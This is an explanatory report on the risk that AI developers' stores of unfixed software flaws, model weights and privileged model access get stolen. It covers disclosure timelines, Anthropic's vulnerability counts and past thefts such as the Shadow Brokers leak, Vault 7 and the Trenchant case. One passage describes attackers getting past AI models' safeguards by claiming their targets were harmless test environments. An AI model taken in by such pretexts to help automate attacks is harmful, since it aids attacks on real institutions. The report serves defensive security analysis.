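# Security threats to AI developers that hold vulnerability data and privileged model access

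## What do AI developers hold that others would steal?

AI developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use their models to search other people's software for security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and withheld it from the public. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company gave more than 40 technology companies early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their products first. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets rules for reporting the flaws it finds. This work makes software safer, but it also leaves a few companies holding records of unfixed flaws and the models that found them. Spies, criminals and dishonest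 employees have reasons to want both.

Some of the secrets AI developers hold concern mathematics. On 2 December 2026, three US bodies issued a joint statement about AI companies. One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the companies had told the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which scramble data so that outsiders cannot read it. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Some press accounts went further. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, wrote of software capable of breaking some encryption standards. The experts cited in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern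 encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that a thief could also take the discoveries, whatever they are.

### The life of one flaw

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is an error in software, hardware or a cryptographic method that lets someone break its security. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, also counts bad settings as vulnerabilities. In an invented example, two volunteers maintain Inkwell, a free program that turns scanned pages into PDF files. Office printers and a hospital's records system rely on it. Inkwell sets aside enough memory for the page size that a file declares, then writes the whole page even when the page is bigger. A skilled attacker could use this error to send a doctored file that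 makes the hospital's computer run commands of the attacker's choosing.

On day 0 a developer's model reads Inkwell's code, suspects the mistake and builds a file that crashes the program. That file is the beginning of an *exploit*, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. The volunteers don't know about the flaw yet, so they have had zero days to repair it, and it is called a *zero-day*. Some people use the term only for flaws unknown to the maker, as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio does in a remark quoted in Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Others also include flaws that the maker knows about but has not yet fixed. The wider meaning is more useful here because a thief can use either kind.

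A record worth stealing exists on day 0, before any human has looked at it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company's record of each finding includes the project, the exact version and location of the faulty code, a severity rating, a technical description, the steps for reproducing the fault, and a proof of concept, which is the test file or program that triggers it. Someone who steals the record doesn't have to find the fault or work out how to trigger it.

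Models raise false alarms, so someone has to check their findings. Anthropic sends many of them to one of six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the fault, judge its severity and write the report. Other findings go to the software's maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, places validation after the report and assigns it to the vendor or a coordinator. Because Anthropic's outside firms validate findings before reporting them, one of those firms may hold the details of Inkwell's flaw before Inkwell's own volunteers do.

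The volunteers get their report on day 14. This starts *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives makers 90 days for anything reported before 1 January 2027. CISA passes reports between finders and makers, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lets it publish 45 days after first trying to reach a maker who does not respond.

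On day 61 the volunteers put a correction, or *patch*, into Inkwell's public code, and they ship it to users on day 68. During that week, anyone can read the change and work backwards to the flaw. The gap matters more than it used to because AI models can now exploit it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this on the Firefox browser with GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. Firefox's makers had published fixes but not yet shipped them, and the model used those fixes to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

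The release comes with a *CVE identifier*, a number in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures that lets everyone be sure they mean the same flaw. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details, which for Inkwell means day 98. The hospital's system stays vulnerable to the flaw until it installs the update on day 150, by which time attackers have had access to the patch for 89 days. Attackers can act much faster than that. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software and that attackers were using it within four days of publication.

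Under its new timetable, Anthropic aims to publish serious flaws reported from January 2027 after 30 days, with 14 more on request if the maker is making progress. Inkwell's limit would then fall on day 58, ten days before the fix, unless Anthropic used its discretion to wait. A shorter deadline reduces the time in which a stolen record is useful, but slow makers may see their flaws described in public before they can repair them.

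The closest real case to this one involves PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Programmers had noted the type of flaw decades earlier but largely forgotten it because it seemed too hard to exploit, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). In August 2026, researchers using new AI models found a way to exploit it, so the method of attack was a more valuable secret than the flaw itself. PHP's maintainers then spent two months on a fix, which they released in October. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a security researcher, calls this close to the best case. Yet Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before publication. That person might have had a leak, a stolen report or their own AI model, and people monitoring their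 servers could not tell which.

### The assets compared

AI developers hold five things that a thief might want, including vulnerability records. The entries below are inferences from how each asset works, not counts of past thefts.

| Asset | Likely thieves | Would the developer notice? | Can anyone undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability data | States, criminals, exploit brokers, some hobbyists | Perhaps only when someone uses a flaw | Flaw by flaw, as makers fix and users update |
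| Privileged model access | Criminals, states, competitors, hobbyists | Often, because the model runs on computers that the developer controls | The developer can close the account; the thief keeps what he learned |
| Model weights | States, competitors, well-funded criminals | Possibly during the copying, hardly ever afterwards | No |
| Research methods | Competitors, states | Rarely, since staff carry them in their heads | No, though their value fades |
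| Customers' code and logs | Criminals, states, the customers' rivals | Late, if at all | Customers can replace passwords and keys, but not code or personal data |

**Vulnerability data** means the reports, test cases, exploits and logs that describe unfixed flaws. A spy agency wants a few good flaws that it can use quietly for years. A ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, wants a flaw that it can use against thousands of companies right away. Exploit brokers buy working exploits and resell them, mostly to governments.

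Most flaws on a stolen list would be of no use to a thief. Google's researchers, whose figures Help Net Security reports, saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026. An AI developer's list is more useful than average, though. Half of the flaws that the researchers attributed to AI discovery let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers think this is largely because companies point their models at important and exposed software. A thief could also use the severity ratings in the records to do much of the sorting.

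Even partial information about an unpublished flaw can be enough to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found such a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. That is one man's experience, but a test by the security firm AISLE is consistent with it. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AISLE gave small, freely available models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found flaws, and that they could detect several of them. The experts Nolan cites took this partly as a reason to doubt that Mythos was so special. It also suggests that a stolen list of the files containing flaws, even without exploits, could save a thief most of the searching.

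Anthropic's public ledger of findings seems designed with the risk of theft in mind. For a flaw it has not yet reported, the company publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the record. The hash does not reveal the text, but it lets anyone check later that the text has not changed. The company keeps the project's name and the type of flaw secret until the disclosure period ends.

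If the full records did leak, software makers would need to fix every flaw in them quickly, but they patch slowly. By 2 November 2026, they had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Cryptographic flaws are harder to fix because no single update can repair a broken method, and every product that uses it has to move to another. US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to methods that should resist quantum computers. The NSA also warns that adversaries are storing encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. A stolen method for breaking encryption could expose messages sent years ago, and nothing installed today would protect them.

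**Privileged model access** means being able to use a model that the public cannot, or a version with fewer refusals and safeguards. Mother Jones, citing The Information, describes hackers who used ordinary access to three companies' models to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America. They got past some safeguards by telling the models that the targets were harmless test environments. They would not have needed to do this with a version that did not refuse. A competitor might want an account for *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers it gets.

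The developer is in its strongest position here because every request passes through computers it controls, so it can watch for odd behaviour and shut the account. However, a thief with a trusted customer's password looks like that customer, and he still knows about any flaws he found before the account was closed.

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without an account and without the developer watching. RAND, a US research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that criminals could use a capable downloadable model to find flaws without leaving traces for the police. Stolen weights would allow the same. People worry most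 about theft by foreign states. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, too low to stop a state like China. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

A developer cannot take back model weights that someone has copied, but the thief's advantage shrinks with time. According to Mother Jones, downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about 6 to 12 months, so a stolen copy of last year's model may be worth little more than a free download.

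**Research methods** are the training recipes, experimental results and internal code that go into the next model. Competitors would want them most, and can get some of them legally by hiring the people who know them. The nearest public example to a theft was an accident on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic put 512,000 lines of its own code on the internet, as Goldstein recounts. The code did not include model weights, so nobody could have used it to run Claude.

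**Customers' code and logs** get less attention. Google's researchers warn about AI gateways, the software through which a company routes its staff's requests to AI models. An intruder there can read access keys and the requests themselves, which may contain personal information or the company's source code. The gateway is on the customer's side, but the developer receives the same requests, and any copies it keeps could also be stolen. When a bank asks a model to look for flaws in its own software, the log holds both the code and the flaws, which makes it vulnerability data even if nobody classifies it that way.

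### Why AI developers differ from older holders

Other organizations held dangerous collections of vulnerability data before AI developers did. A software maker holds reports about its own products, and a coordinator like CERT/CC holds reports about many makers' products without needing a stock of working exploits. The NSA is the closest precedent, since it had people who found flaws, a store of what they found, and the tools to exploit them. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools that most experts believe were the NSA's. But an intelligence agency works in secret with vetted staff, and does not sell outsiders the services of the people who find flaws for it.

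An AI developer's model that finds flaws and writes exploits is also its product, or closely related to it. Platformer quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying of Mythos that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project. That company also deals with outside firms that check the findings, partners with early access, contractors, and customers who send in requests all day. Knowledge of the cryptographic discoveries has also spread beyond those who made them. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said publicly that he had been briefed on something he could not yet describe. Such briefings help defenders prepare, but they also add to the places where a spy might look.

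Keeping the vulnerability list and the model in one company also makes a theft harder to recover from. A stolen list eventually becomes worthless as software makers fix the flaws on it, but a thief who also takes the model can find new flaws while they are still fixing the old ones.

A theft may give the thief little more than a head start of several months if rivals and free models soon find the same flaws. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that it was naive to assume others could not replicate Mythos's results very soon. Even so, a six-month head start would have covered the full 150 days between the discovery of Inkwell's flaw and the hospital's update.

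## How many unfixed flaws do AI developers know about?

In November 2026, Anthropic knew of an estimated 5,400 to 8,600 unfixed flaws in open-source software, based on the company's own figures. The estimate excludes closed products such as Windows, any flaws in classified systems, and whatever flaws OpenAI and Google know about. The figures Anthropic gave over the year are hard to compare because they measure different things.

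### Anthropic's counts from April to November

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of zero-days. Its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. They had put each program in an isolated container, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it work. They gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy filtered out trivial reports at the end.

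The figure of "thousands" was an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The researchers reasoned that if the other reports were as accurate, they had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch, partly because so much of it relied on 198 reviews. It also pointed out that Anthropic itself had said one of the showcase flaws, in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to exploit.

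A larger sample partly supported the critics. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, gives results for 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical severity. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical. If that 62.4% holds for all 6,202 findings with such a rating, nearly 3,900 are serious, so there probably were thousands of serious flaws, although the model had overrated many findings.

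In May, Anthropic reported more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. It attributes them in one sentence to itself and its roughly 50 partners, and in another to the partners alone. Outsiders can't check the total because the company withheld most details of the partners' findings to protect users. The total also includes some flaws that were already fixed. Mozilla, for instance, had found and repaired 271 in a single version of Firefox.

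The open-source figures are easier to track because Anthropic keeps them on a public dashboard. The Decoder recorded the counts for 22 May, and Anthropic last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
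| Reports to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

The estimate at the start of this section comes from the last column. The firms had judged 6,009 findings real. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws in that group, about 5,400 remained open. Adding the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without review gives about 8,600, but some of those reports are false alarms. Both figures may be too high because the firms count a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it, and Anthropic doesn't hear of every patch.

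About 28,000 more candidates had gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer. A candidate can be just a crash or a guess by the model. The firms also prioritize the findings that look most serious, so their 94% confirmation rate may not hold for the rest. A thief with a capable model could still search the candidates for real flaws.

### Chains of flaws

Attackers often need to combine several flaws into an *attack chain*. For example, a browser runs each web page inside a *sandbox*, which keeps the page's code away from the rest of the computer, so a flaw inside the sandbox is of limited use without another that leads out. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (27 October 2026) described five attack chains that an unreleased research model had built.

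The Chrome chain used four flaws. Kumari writes in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that loading a web page on a Mac was enough for the attack to open the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for any program an attacker might choose. Google assigned 62 CVE identifiers to the Chrome findings and had patched them all by version 156. Thirteen of these flaws let an attacker escape the sandbox, and 21 could compromise the process that draws web pages. The other chains stole data from other websites through Safari, took photos from a locked Android phone, crashed Windows machines, and ran commands with full privileges on Linux servers.

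Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* cautions that the results are Anthropic's own and that the company offers no evidence that anyone has reproduced them. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026), the security site The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix that Anthropic says Google made. The public CVE entry for the Windows flaw also lists a different component from the one Anthropic named. The Chrome findings are better supported, since Google's release notes credit Anthropic's researchers and Claude with some of the fixes. Until those fixes came out, Anthropic knew about the flaws and had a working way to combine them, so anyone who stole that information could have skipped the hardest part of the work.

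Comparable figures for OpenAI and Google are scarce. Kumari reports that OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than ten in WebKit, the engine inside Safari, but not how many are still unfixed. OpenAI's project for this work, Patch the Planet, also covers operating systems. For Google, Live in the Future's *Anthropic Said Its AI Found 'Thousands' of Zero-Days* gives a total of over 10,000 bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, which tests open-source programs by feeding them random input. The article cites no source for that total and doesn't give the number still unfixed. Either company could know of as many unfixed flaws as Anthropic does, or far fewer.

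### Do embargoes explain the missing CVEs?

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found very few public CVEs, though thousands of serious flaws should produce many. Anthropic's April announcement mentioned only one CVE, for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and in June the company's public ledger did not list it. The ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had claimed 88 security advisories.

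Live in the Future cites a complaint from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in cURL, four were false alarms and one was minor, and Stenberg called the hype "primarily marketing". The article is a shaky source because it mistakes 181 working exploits in a Firefox test for 181 separate flaws. Five reports about one heavily audited program are also weaker evidence than a review of 6,376 findings, even if the firms that did the review were working for Anthropic.

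Embargoes are the main reason so few flaws were made public in the spring. Anthropic gives software makers 90 days to patch a flaw, and in May it said it waits around 45 more days after a patch, longer than the 30 in the Inkwell example. A flaw it reported on the day of the April announcement could have stayed secret until July, or until late August at the longest, so any count of CVEs in June was bound to be low.

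The gap between 88 and 27 probably exists because Anthropic was counting flaws that had received an identifier, and an identifier can exist for months before anyone publishes it. The company contributed to the confusion by describing 65 of the advisories as public in its May update.

By November, embargoes explained much less. Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE identifiers, and its public list shows 95 of them, now including the one for FreeBSD. Anthropic says it left out the other 135 because their disclosure periods are still running or the body responsible has not published them. That is believable, but it doesn't account for the thousands of reports with no CVE.

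Everything that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had passed even the longest limit by early October. Yet by November makers had patched only 629 flaws from the whole year. Even if all of those patches were for spring reports, about 970 of the 1,596 spring reports would have remained open, minus any duplicates that Anthropic has since removed. By autumn, slow repair was the main reason that the CVE count understated what Anthropic had found. The count would have been too low anyway, because some makers fix flaws without requesting a CVE and many use GitHub's own advisories, of which Anthropic counts 503.

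### How the store grows

A result from the mathematics of queues, *Little's law*, relates the size of a store to how fast things enter it and how long they stay:

flaws held = discovery rate × average time to fix

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer finds 500 flaws a month and each stays unfixed for three months. The developer would know of 1,500 unfixed flaws at any time. Thieves who broke in six months apart would steal almost entirely different flaws, but about the same number of them. If software makers halved the repair time, the total would fall to 750. If a better model doubled the discoveries and repairs took just as long, it would rise to 3,000.

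The relevant period for a thief is how long a flaw stays usable, which was 150 days, or about five months, for Inkwell's. At 500 discoveries a month, there would be 2,500 usable flaws, although other attackers could learn of the later ones from the patches.

The law applies to a store of constant size, but Anthropic's is growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, while makers patched about 100 a month. The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, makers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws.

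These figures clash with Anthropic's statement in May that high- and critical-severity flaws take two weeks to patch on average. If that average held for all reports, 650 a month would leave only about 300 flaws open at once. The average presumably covers only flaws that makers had already patched (75 of the 530 serious ones in May), and easy flaws tend to get patched first. Makers may also be leaving milder flaws until later.

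How quickly flaws get fixed depends heavily on who fixes them. Business customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Volunteer maintainers have to handle reports from outsiders, often in addition to many poor AI-generated ones, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the flaws on a stolen list of unfixed flaws would therefore be in volunteer-run projects, which much of the internet depends on.

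### Will someone else find the same flaw?

A stolen flaw loses value when someone else finds it independently, which researchers call *rediscovery*. If a defender finds it, the maker can fix it sooner. If another attacker finds it, the thief loses exclusive access, and someone is more likely to notice the flaw as more people use it.

AI search probably makes rediscovery more common, because many people now use similar models to search the same programs. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of Mythos a different file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Duplicates still turned up, and in November Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings because many repeated others on its own list. Anthropic and OpenAI have each searched Chrome, Safari, Firefox, OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Tom's Hardware noted that some of the Linux flaws in Anthropic's April total had recently been patched,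 which suggests that someone else had found them first. *Claude Mythos*, a post on a personal blog, reports a credible challenge to the FreeBSD showcase, on the grounds that smaller models already find that flaw.

None of this shows how often different searchers find the same flaws. One model finding the same flaws repeatedly is weak evidence that a different model, or a person, would find them too.

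Difficult flaws may stay secret for longer. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, and the worst flaw they found was a 27-year-old mistake that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Suppose that each run had a chance *p* of finding the flaw and that other people made *n* independent runs. The chance that at least one of them would find it is

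1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of finding the flaw is about 10% with 100 runs, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. One success is a poor basis for estimating *p*, and runs of the same model are not really independent. Still, the formula shows how quickly others can find a secret flaw once searching is cheap. A flaw that human reviewers missed for 27 years might be found within a few months if several organisations could each afford a few thousand runs.

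Rediscovery would hurt a patient spy agency more than a ransomware gang that plans to attack this week. It is also limited comfort to defenders, because when makers are years behind on repairs, an attacker may well find a flaw on the list before its maker fixes it.

### Discoveries that take years to repair

The cryptographic discoveries that AI companies reported to the US government in late 2026 would stay useful to a thief for much longer. On 2 December, the NSA published its own statement as well as the joint one with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

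The two statements differ in tone. In its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". Matishak and Martin report that the agency urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The phrase "no immediate and widespread threat" comes from the joint statement, which was also meant for industry and the public. The statements are compatible, because a discovery could threaten one rarely used system today, or a common one in ten years, without the threat being both immediate and widespread.

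The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies also expect such AI capabilities to reach criminals and hostile states. The agencies are therefore planning for others to be able to make similar discoveries, with or without a theft.

In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. It suggested a larger version of RSA, an older and very common method, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, so it probably did not expect that version to fail soon. According to CBS News, operators should also isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix at once.

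According to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance but did not explain the discoveries. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince called the matter "a big deal". The public still doesn't know which companies made the discoveries, which systems they affect, how practical an attack would be, or how many people have the details.

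Anthropic published a separate cryptographic result on 30 November, two days before the government's statements. An unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind *lattice cryptography*, which two of the new quantum-resistant standards depend on. Anthropic showed the work to the government and outside cryptographers before publishing it. The company wrote that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice concerned.

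The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports what members of that group told Fortune. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said an attack would need far more computing power than is realistic. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies had the lattice result in mind. The NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards in its guidance unchanged, so the agencies probably weren't referring to that result alone. The lattice result is also already public, so theft is a concern only for the undisclosed discoveries.

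Details of unfixed flaws may need protection for years, partly because some equipment cannot be updated. The 2035 deadline for US agencies comes from a presidential order of June 2026. According to Matishak and Martin, the order also requires agencies to protect their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography. The Free Press Journal instead reports that the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. Even on that faster schedule, someone who stole the details in December 2026 could have at least three years to use them.

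Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrid schemes, which combine several encryption methods. With a good hybrid, an attacker who had secretly found a way to break only one method could not read a message.

Little's law applies here too. As another hypothetical example, if AI companies discovered just one such flaw a year and each took nine years to fix, they would be guarding information about nine unfixed flaws at once.

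## What followed when hacking tools were stolen?

Thieves have taken hacking tools from spy agencies and their contractors, and attackers later used a few of those tools to cause billions of dollars of damage. Where the dates are public, the agencies and contractors took a year or more to discover the thefts. The most expensive attacks came after a patch was available and hit machines that did not have it installed.

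### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the *Equation Group*, the name security researchers gave to what was probably the NSA's hacking team. The first files were mostly installation scripts, settings for the servers that control hacked machines, and exploits for particular routers and firewalls. Schneier on Security's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* dates the theft to 2013. If that is right, the thieves had about three years to use the tools before the public heard of them.

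The group offered the rest of its collection to the highest bidder, but hardly anyone paid. The security company Symantec looked up the group's Bitcoin address for its question-and-answer page *Equation* and found 63 payments totaling about $1,023. The makers of the affected products had to study the published files like everyone else. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks found an attack on its firewalls that way.

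In April 2017, the group gave away a large final batch of tools. It included *EternalBlue*, an exploit for Windows, and *DoublePulsar*, a *backdoor*, which is a program that lets an attacker return to a computer they have already broken into. Microsoft had patched the flaws behind EternalBlue and several related exploits in March, but many people had still not installed the patch in May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue. The NotPetya attack also used leaked NSA tools. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), each attack did billions of dollars of damage.

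From March onwards, skilled attackers could have worked backwards from Microsoft's patch to find the flaws. The Shadow Brokers saved them that work and gave a finished exploit to attackers who could never have built one.

### A group that had the tools first

A Chinese espionage group was using some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how the group, which other researchers call APT3 or Gothic Panda, attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and a school or university in Belgium an hour later. It installed a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar in both attacks.

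Buckeye installed the backdoor with an exploit tool that combined two Windows flaws. One leaked information about how the computer's memory was arranged, which the attackers could use to exploit the other flaw, corrupt the memory and run commands with full control of the machine. Both were zero-days at the time. Microsoft patched the memory-corruption flaw in March 2017, about a year after Buckeye's first known attack. The information leak remained unpatched until 12 March 2019, almost three years after that attack and six months after Symantec had reported it.

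Two of the exploits that the Shadow Brokers released used the same memory-corruption flaw as Buckeye's attack, but they used other methods to find the memory layout. A single Microsoft patch in March 2017 blocked a step that all three attacks needed, but did not fix the information leak that Buckeye used.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the tools. Its preferred explanation is that Buckeye captured network traffic from an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from it. Symantec considered theft from a badly secured server or a leak by a disloyal insider less likely. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar had code for newer versions of Windows than the leaked version did, so it probably didn't come from the Shadow Brokers' collection. Buckeye also never used the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which suggests that it obtained only a few of them.

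If Symantec's explanation is right, nobody broke into the NSA in this case, and no alarm on its own network would have gone off. Dark Reading's *How a Chinese Nation-State Group Reverse-Engineered NSA Attack Tools* quotes one person who says that anyone who runs offensive operations should expect the tools to be used against them.

Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but someone kept using its exploit tool and backdoor until at least September 2018. Symantec also found a copy of the exploit tool built in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw.

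### The CIA's Vault 7

In 2016, an insider took a large collection of material about the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing as *Vault 7* in March 2017. IOL's *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems* reports that the agency discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks published the material, and might otherwise never have known.

Seven months later, a CIA task force finished an internal review. Prosecutors used part of it as evidence against Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer whom they accused of leaking to WikiLeaks. Senator Ron Wyden published that excerpt in June 2020. It describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

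The reviewers could not say how much data the CIA had lost because the agency had not monitored what users did on the network where its hackers developed their tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* gives a range of 180 gigabytes to 32 terabytes, while The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach* puts the maximum at 34 terabytes.

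The unit also lacked other basic precautions. According to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020), employees shared administrator passwords, and the unit neither restricted thumb drives nor divided its network to limit who could reach which tools. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that these weaknesses were common in other organisations. The CIA's reviewers blamed a culture that put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, and a unit that was more interested in building hacking tools than in protecting them.

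They also criticised the unit for failing to prepare "mitigation packages" in case its tools leaked. The published excerpt doesn't describe these packages, but they would presumably list the flaws each tool used, the makers to warn, and the traces that would help victims recognise an attack. If the owner has to compile all this after a leak, attackers have more time to use the tools before defenders can respond.

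The best-documented damage was to the CIA itself. It shut down some operations, and foreign adversaries learned about its techniques. Public accounts of the review do not connect Vault 7 with any attack on the scale of WannaCry.

### The executive who sold exploits to Russia

L3Harris Trenchant, part of a US defence contractor, builds exploits for the US government and close allies. It kept its code on an *air-gapped* network, which has no internet connection, to prevent outsiders from breaking in. But one employee, Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity and data on the network. He later became the company's general manager.

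In April 2022, Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), drawing on court documents, reports that he copied code onto a portable hard drive at Trenchant's offices in Sydney and Washington, moved it to a personal computer, and removed anything that linked it to him or the company. By June 2025 he had sold eight tools. His contracts were worth more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

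Operation Zero's contracts with Williams included offers of further payments for keeping his exploits working, because an exploit can stop working when a developer changes the software it targets. In one contract, he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

Trenchant learned in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that a foreign broker had some of its code. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* says the FBI alerted the company. Trenchant started an internal investigation and put Williams in charge of the person running it. The company then suspended and fired one of Williams's subordinates, a developer it suspected of stealing Chrome exploits. The developer denied taking anything and said he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to those for Chrome. Lawfare cites a report that Trenchant had separate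 teams for the two products. Separating teams limits what an ordinary developer can steal, but it did not stop Williams.

He signed his last contract in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, and sent the code days before he met with FBI agents. In July he told them how a thief would most likely have taken code off the secure network, and he later admitted using that method himself. He confessed in August, 40 months after his first contact with the broker. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

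The harm caused by the crime is harder to establish than the crime itself. The Department of Justice puts the company's loss at $35 million, which was Williams's own estimate for only two of the eight tools. Zero Day reports that the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, in addition to the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay. Neither amount measures any harm to the people whose devices the tools could attack. A US attorney said that the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but prosecutors have not publicly said which products the tools targeted, so outsiders can't check whether the makers have fixed the flaws.

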